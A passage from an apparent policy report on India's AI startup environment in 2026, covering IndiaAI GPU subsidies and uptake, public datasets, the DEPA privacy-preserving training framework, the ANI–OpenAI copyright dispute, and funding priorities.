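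Some onboarded chips may not be running. By June 2025, suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 approved GPUs, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*.

The price of computing power depends on the chip and what the startup uses it for. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the lowest bids in the first three rounds averaged nearly ₹115 an hour, and about ₹140 for Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train large models. The government pays 40% of the cost for most work and all of it for companies it has chosen to build foundation models, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. A 40% subsidy would cut the average bid to about ₹69 an hour and the H100 bid to about ₹84.

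Suppose the Bengaluru firm that fine-tunes speech models rents eight H100s for two weeks. It would pay about ₹2.3 lakh instead of ₹3.8 lakh. The ₹1.5 lakh saving is far smaller than ₹20 lakh, the lowest rupee estimate of a startup's yearly data protection costs. The saving would be larger compared with ordinary commercial prices, which officials say are higher than the bids.

### How much has reached startups

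Digital India describes the GPUs as available to Indian startups and academia, but government bodies also use the scheme heavily. Of the 190 projects approved by March, 78 belonged to government entities, 46 to startups and small businesses, 30 to early-stage startups, and 36 to academics, researchers and students. Startups and small businesses, including early-stage startups, therefore had 40% of the projects, though their share of the computing time may differ.

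In August the government told Parliament that it had approved 237 projects and 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That averages about 39,000 hours per project, enough to run eight GPUs for nearly seven months. But the pool of 38,231 GPUs could supply all the approved hours in about ten days.

The total probably leaves out the largest allocations, which go to companies building foundation models. In 2025 Sarvam, a Bengaluru startup that builds models for Indian languages, received 4,096 of the 4,423 GPUs allocated up to then and nearly ₹99 crore of the ₹111.85 crore in subsidies, according to *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a press report reposted on a phone maker's forum. Running continuously, those 4,096 GPUs would use 9.3 million hours in just over three months.

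Most of the early subsidy went to a single startup. The government has since chosen 20 foundation model proposals, which may have spread the money more widely. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government could take 1–2% of Sarvam in return for its computing support. Sarvam was raising $300 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, so the stake would be worth $15–30 million.

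### Idle chips and long queues

In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government therefore planned to let the mission's suppliers sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world. Two weeks later, founders and investors told the same newspaper that they could not get enough chips and described waits of three to four months for GPUs (*Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip*, 2026). Sheetal Lalwani, co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said suppliers had promised him chips in three to six months.

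Both accounts can be true, because the companies in the queue often want something the mission doesn't offer. The robotics company CynLr, for example, was waiting for GPU cards. Juspay wanted more GPUs so that it could run open models at a fixed cost instead of paying a foreign lab for each piece of text. Many new startups already have free credits from cloud companies, so they have little reason in their first year to apply to a ministry for a discount. Some of the mission's GPUs also come from AMD and Intel, and developers whose software runs on Nvidia chips may not want to adapt it.

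MeitY has changed its terms to address the low uptake. In the latest bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government will buy five years of computing time from the winners and hand it out as people apply. This moves the risk of idle chips from the suppliers to the taxpayer. It could also help small companies. Rahul Agarwalla of the investor SenseAI Ventures says three-year commitments are the better way to secure capacity, but startups struggle to forecast what they will need.

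The AIGEG could ask MeitY to publish waiting times, speed up approvals or reserve computing hours for small firms, but it can do very little about the worldwide chip shortage.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that chips are the wrong thing to subsidise. He writes that computing takes more than 40% of the mission's budget, although its price falls every year without India's help, while good data in Indian languages remains scarce. The low uptake supports his argument, but the queues count against it, and CynLr's founder says prices for industrial chips sometimes double or triple. Lower prices in a few years also won't help a startup that runs out of cash this year.

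### Public datasets

The mission's data platform, AIKosh, lets developers download datasets and models. In February 2026, the government's summary of the guidelines listed more than 9,500 datasets on the platform, while a Press Information Bureau paper listed 7,541. Both listed 273 models. By December 2025 the platform had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, roughly three per item. The figures don't show how many of those downloads were used in a product.

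In July 2026 Vaishnaw said the government might also start a data trust at IIT Hyderabad, according to Prokerala's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026). The trust would hold Indian datasets for particular sectors and let startups, researchers and companies use them under set policies.

Platforms like these suit data that the owner is willing to publish. The Pune startup needs records of which shopkeepers repaid their loans, and no bank will publish those.

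### Training on data that stays with its owner

On 30 October 2026 MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, launched a handbook aimed at this problem. It describes the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI training, which MeitY developed with iSPIRT, a technology think tank. Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) reports that DEPA would let startups train models on data from banks, hospitals and public agencies without receiving the raw data. The Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, said that "the model travels to the data", as quoted in webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026).

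iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training* explains the main components. For the Pune startup and a bank, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The startup finds the bank's dataset on an exchange. The bank has already removed names and other direct identifiers.
2. The two sign an electronic contract that sets the purpose, the privacy safeguards and any payment. Software enforces these terms.
3. The startup's model and the bank's records meet in a "confidential clean room", an isolated computing environment. The bank can check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with it.
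4. The model trains inside the clean room, with random noise added to limit what it can learn about any one shopkeeper.
5. The startup takes away the trained model and never sees the records.

The noise provides differential privacy. If the privacy setting is ε, adding a particular shopkeeper's data to a dataset can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1, the probability can rise by about 11%, so someone studying the finished model learns almost nothing about her. At ε = 1, it can nearly triple. In training, the software usually caps how far each record can shift the model, then adds noise to the total. More noise increases privacy but makes the model less accurate. Accuracy tends to suffer most for small groups, so a lender's private model might misjudge shopkeepers in remote districts.

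DEPA is still a draft framework. *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) reports that pilots are planned in finance and healthcare. The code page for iSPIRT's *DEPA for Training* describes the software as a work in progress and warns against using it in production. The existing tools handle credit-risk models and medical scans, but iSPIRT had not yet added fine-tuning for language models, which the Bengaluru speech firm and many others would probably want.

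The harder problem is persuading the bank to share its data. The framework doesn't require it to, and the handbook says the costs of sharing often outweigh the benefits for the data holder. Payment through the contract might make sharing worthwhile. The bank would also have to consider its consent duties under the DPDP Act, because the handbook says people can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. The handbook's estimate that DEPA could unlock $500 billion for India's economy by 2030 assumes that many institutions will take part.

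The AIGEG could help with the pilots, since both Krishnan and Sood are members. But the pilots will need support from the RBI and the health ministry, and neither has a seat in the group.

### Copyright and AI training

A developer that trains on newspapers, books or recordings also needs to know whether it must pay for them. The news agency ANI has sued OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop while the case continues. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the ruling the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright.

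The judge found that the training counts as "fair dealing", according to Kishor's *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT* (2026). Mishra reports in *Delhi HC Refuses To Restrain OpenAI* that the court found no infringement "at this stage", so the final judgment could differ. The court also considered the chatbot's answers separately from its training, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC's OpenAI-ANI ruling* (2026). A startup whose model repeats whole articles could therefore face a claim even if it trained the model lawfully.

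ANI has appealed, and in September the court asked OpenAI to respond, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). ANI argues that Indian law allows "fair dealing", not "fair use". Under American fair use, a court can excuse copying for almost any purpose after weighing several factors. India's Copyright Act lists the purposes that qualify as fair dealing, including private research, criticism and news reporting. Training a commercial model does not obviously fit any of them.

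The commerce ministry prefers a compulsory licence. In a working paper from December 2025, its industry department proposed letting developers train on any work they can lawfully access. Copyright owners could not refuse, but a central body would collect royalties for them. Once developers started selling the product, they would pay a share of their revenue, and a government-appointed committee would set the rate. Nasscom disagreed and wanted an exception that would let developers train without paying.

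Justice Bansal's reasoning also differed from the ministry's. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports the judge's view that developing language models would be economically unviable if developers needed licences from many sources. A single compulsory licence would avoid the many negotiations, but developers would still have to pay.

| Rule on training | What a small developer would pay | Position on 6 December 2026 |
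|---|---|---|
| Training is fair dealing | No licence fee, but it might have to defend a lawsuit | Provisional view of the Delhi High Court, under appeal |
| Each owner must give permission | Separate fees, plus the cost of negotiating with every publisher | Possible if ANI wins and Parliament doesn't change the law |
| Compulsory licence | A share of revenue | A proposal that does not appear to have become a bill |

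If the royalty were 1% of revenue, a developer with annual revenue of ₹2 crore would owe ₹2 lakh, and one with ₹200 crore would owe ₹2 crore. Small firms would find this easier to bear than fixed compliance costs. However, a startup would owe the royalty even in a loss-making year, and it might have to keep records of all its training data. The English-tutoring startup, which rents a finished model, would probably pay nothing directly, though its supplier could raise prices.

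The AI Governance Guidelines lean towards developers. EY's *AI governance guidelines* quotes the committee as saying that copyright law may need to change "to enable large-scale training of AI models", while adequately protecting copyright holders. The AIGEG is meant to settle this kind of difference between ministries, but the commerce ministry is not a member, so MeitY would have to negotiate with it outside the group.

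### Where the AIGEG may steer public money

In April 2026 officials told Aryan that the AIGEG would direct most funding to a limited number of AI uses in healthcare, agriculture and education, and would expect measurable results within 12 to 18 months. EnterpriseAM reports only that the three sectors are among those under consideration. Neither identifies which budget the money would come from. The AIGEG has no budget of its own, so it would have to persuade MeitY and other departments to redirect theirs.

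The deadline would matter as much as the choice of sectors, because it favours companies whose products already work and show results quickly. A startup that already sends crop advice to farmers through a state agriculture department could report on one or two harvests. The English-tutoring startup could compare test scores at the start and end of a school year, if it can solve its problem with children's data. Large IT companies would also do well, because they can put staff on a government project immediately.

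A startup with a new X-ray reader would struggle, even though it works in healthcare. It could need eighteen months just to get the approvals to sell to a hospital, and it would have no results to report before then. Labs that train foundation models would also find the deadline short. The Pune credit startup and the coding tool would fall outside the three sectors and could lose support they might otherwise have received.

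Concentrating the money has an advantage. A contract to supply every government clinic in a state would help a young company more than a small grant would, and it would give the company evidence to show other customers. But officials might choose the wrong uses and leave good ideas elsewhere without support.

EconoTimes' *India Identifies 762 Government Problem Statements for Potential AI Solutions* (2026) reports that by October the Cabinet Secretariat had listed 762 problems that AI might solve across 62 ministries and departments. Each could become a contract for a startup, but the government has set no date for turning them into projects. By August the mission's competitions had led to 62 prototypes and 20 products in use in public institutions.

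### Private investment

Private money matters more than grants to most startups, and the AIGEG can influence it only indirectly, for example through its "deploy" and "defer" labels. Indian AI startups raised about $643 million in 2025 across 100 deals, according to the data company Tracxn, while American ones raised more than $120 billion. There appears to be no comparable total yet for 2026. Sarvam's $300 million round would be almost half of India's 2025 total, so one large deal can raise the industry's total for a year even if most founders notice no difference.

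Business Standard's October report describes funding as "flowing" but gives no totals, and the investors in the report spoke about companies they back. Founders who failed to raise money would probably describe the market differently.

### What founders call their main obstacle

There seems to be no good survey in which founders of Indian AI startups rank regulation against chips, data and money. The nearest is the Nasscom survey described earlier, in which more than twice as many executives cited a lack of good data as cited regulatory uncertainty. However, that survey was about responsible AI practices and was not limited to startups. Business Standard's interviews point to chips, but its reporters were covering that subject.

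The Competition Commission has looked at what keeps new companies out of AI markets. AZB & Partners report that its remedies include support for open-source AI, systems that work together, and training for workers, none of which involves removing a rule.

This evidence suggests that data and computing power hold back more companies than regulation does, though it is too limited to show how many more. The main obstacle also depends on what a company makes. A lab training a speech model from scratch needs thousands of GPUs and recordings in many languages, and few of the current rules would stop it. The founders of the loan assistant can rent a finished model in an afternoon, but may then spend months answering a bank's questions about data and audits.

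MeitY already has contact details for the teams behind 237 computing projects, so it could ask them at little expense what delayed their last product and by how many weeks.
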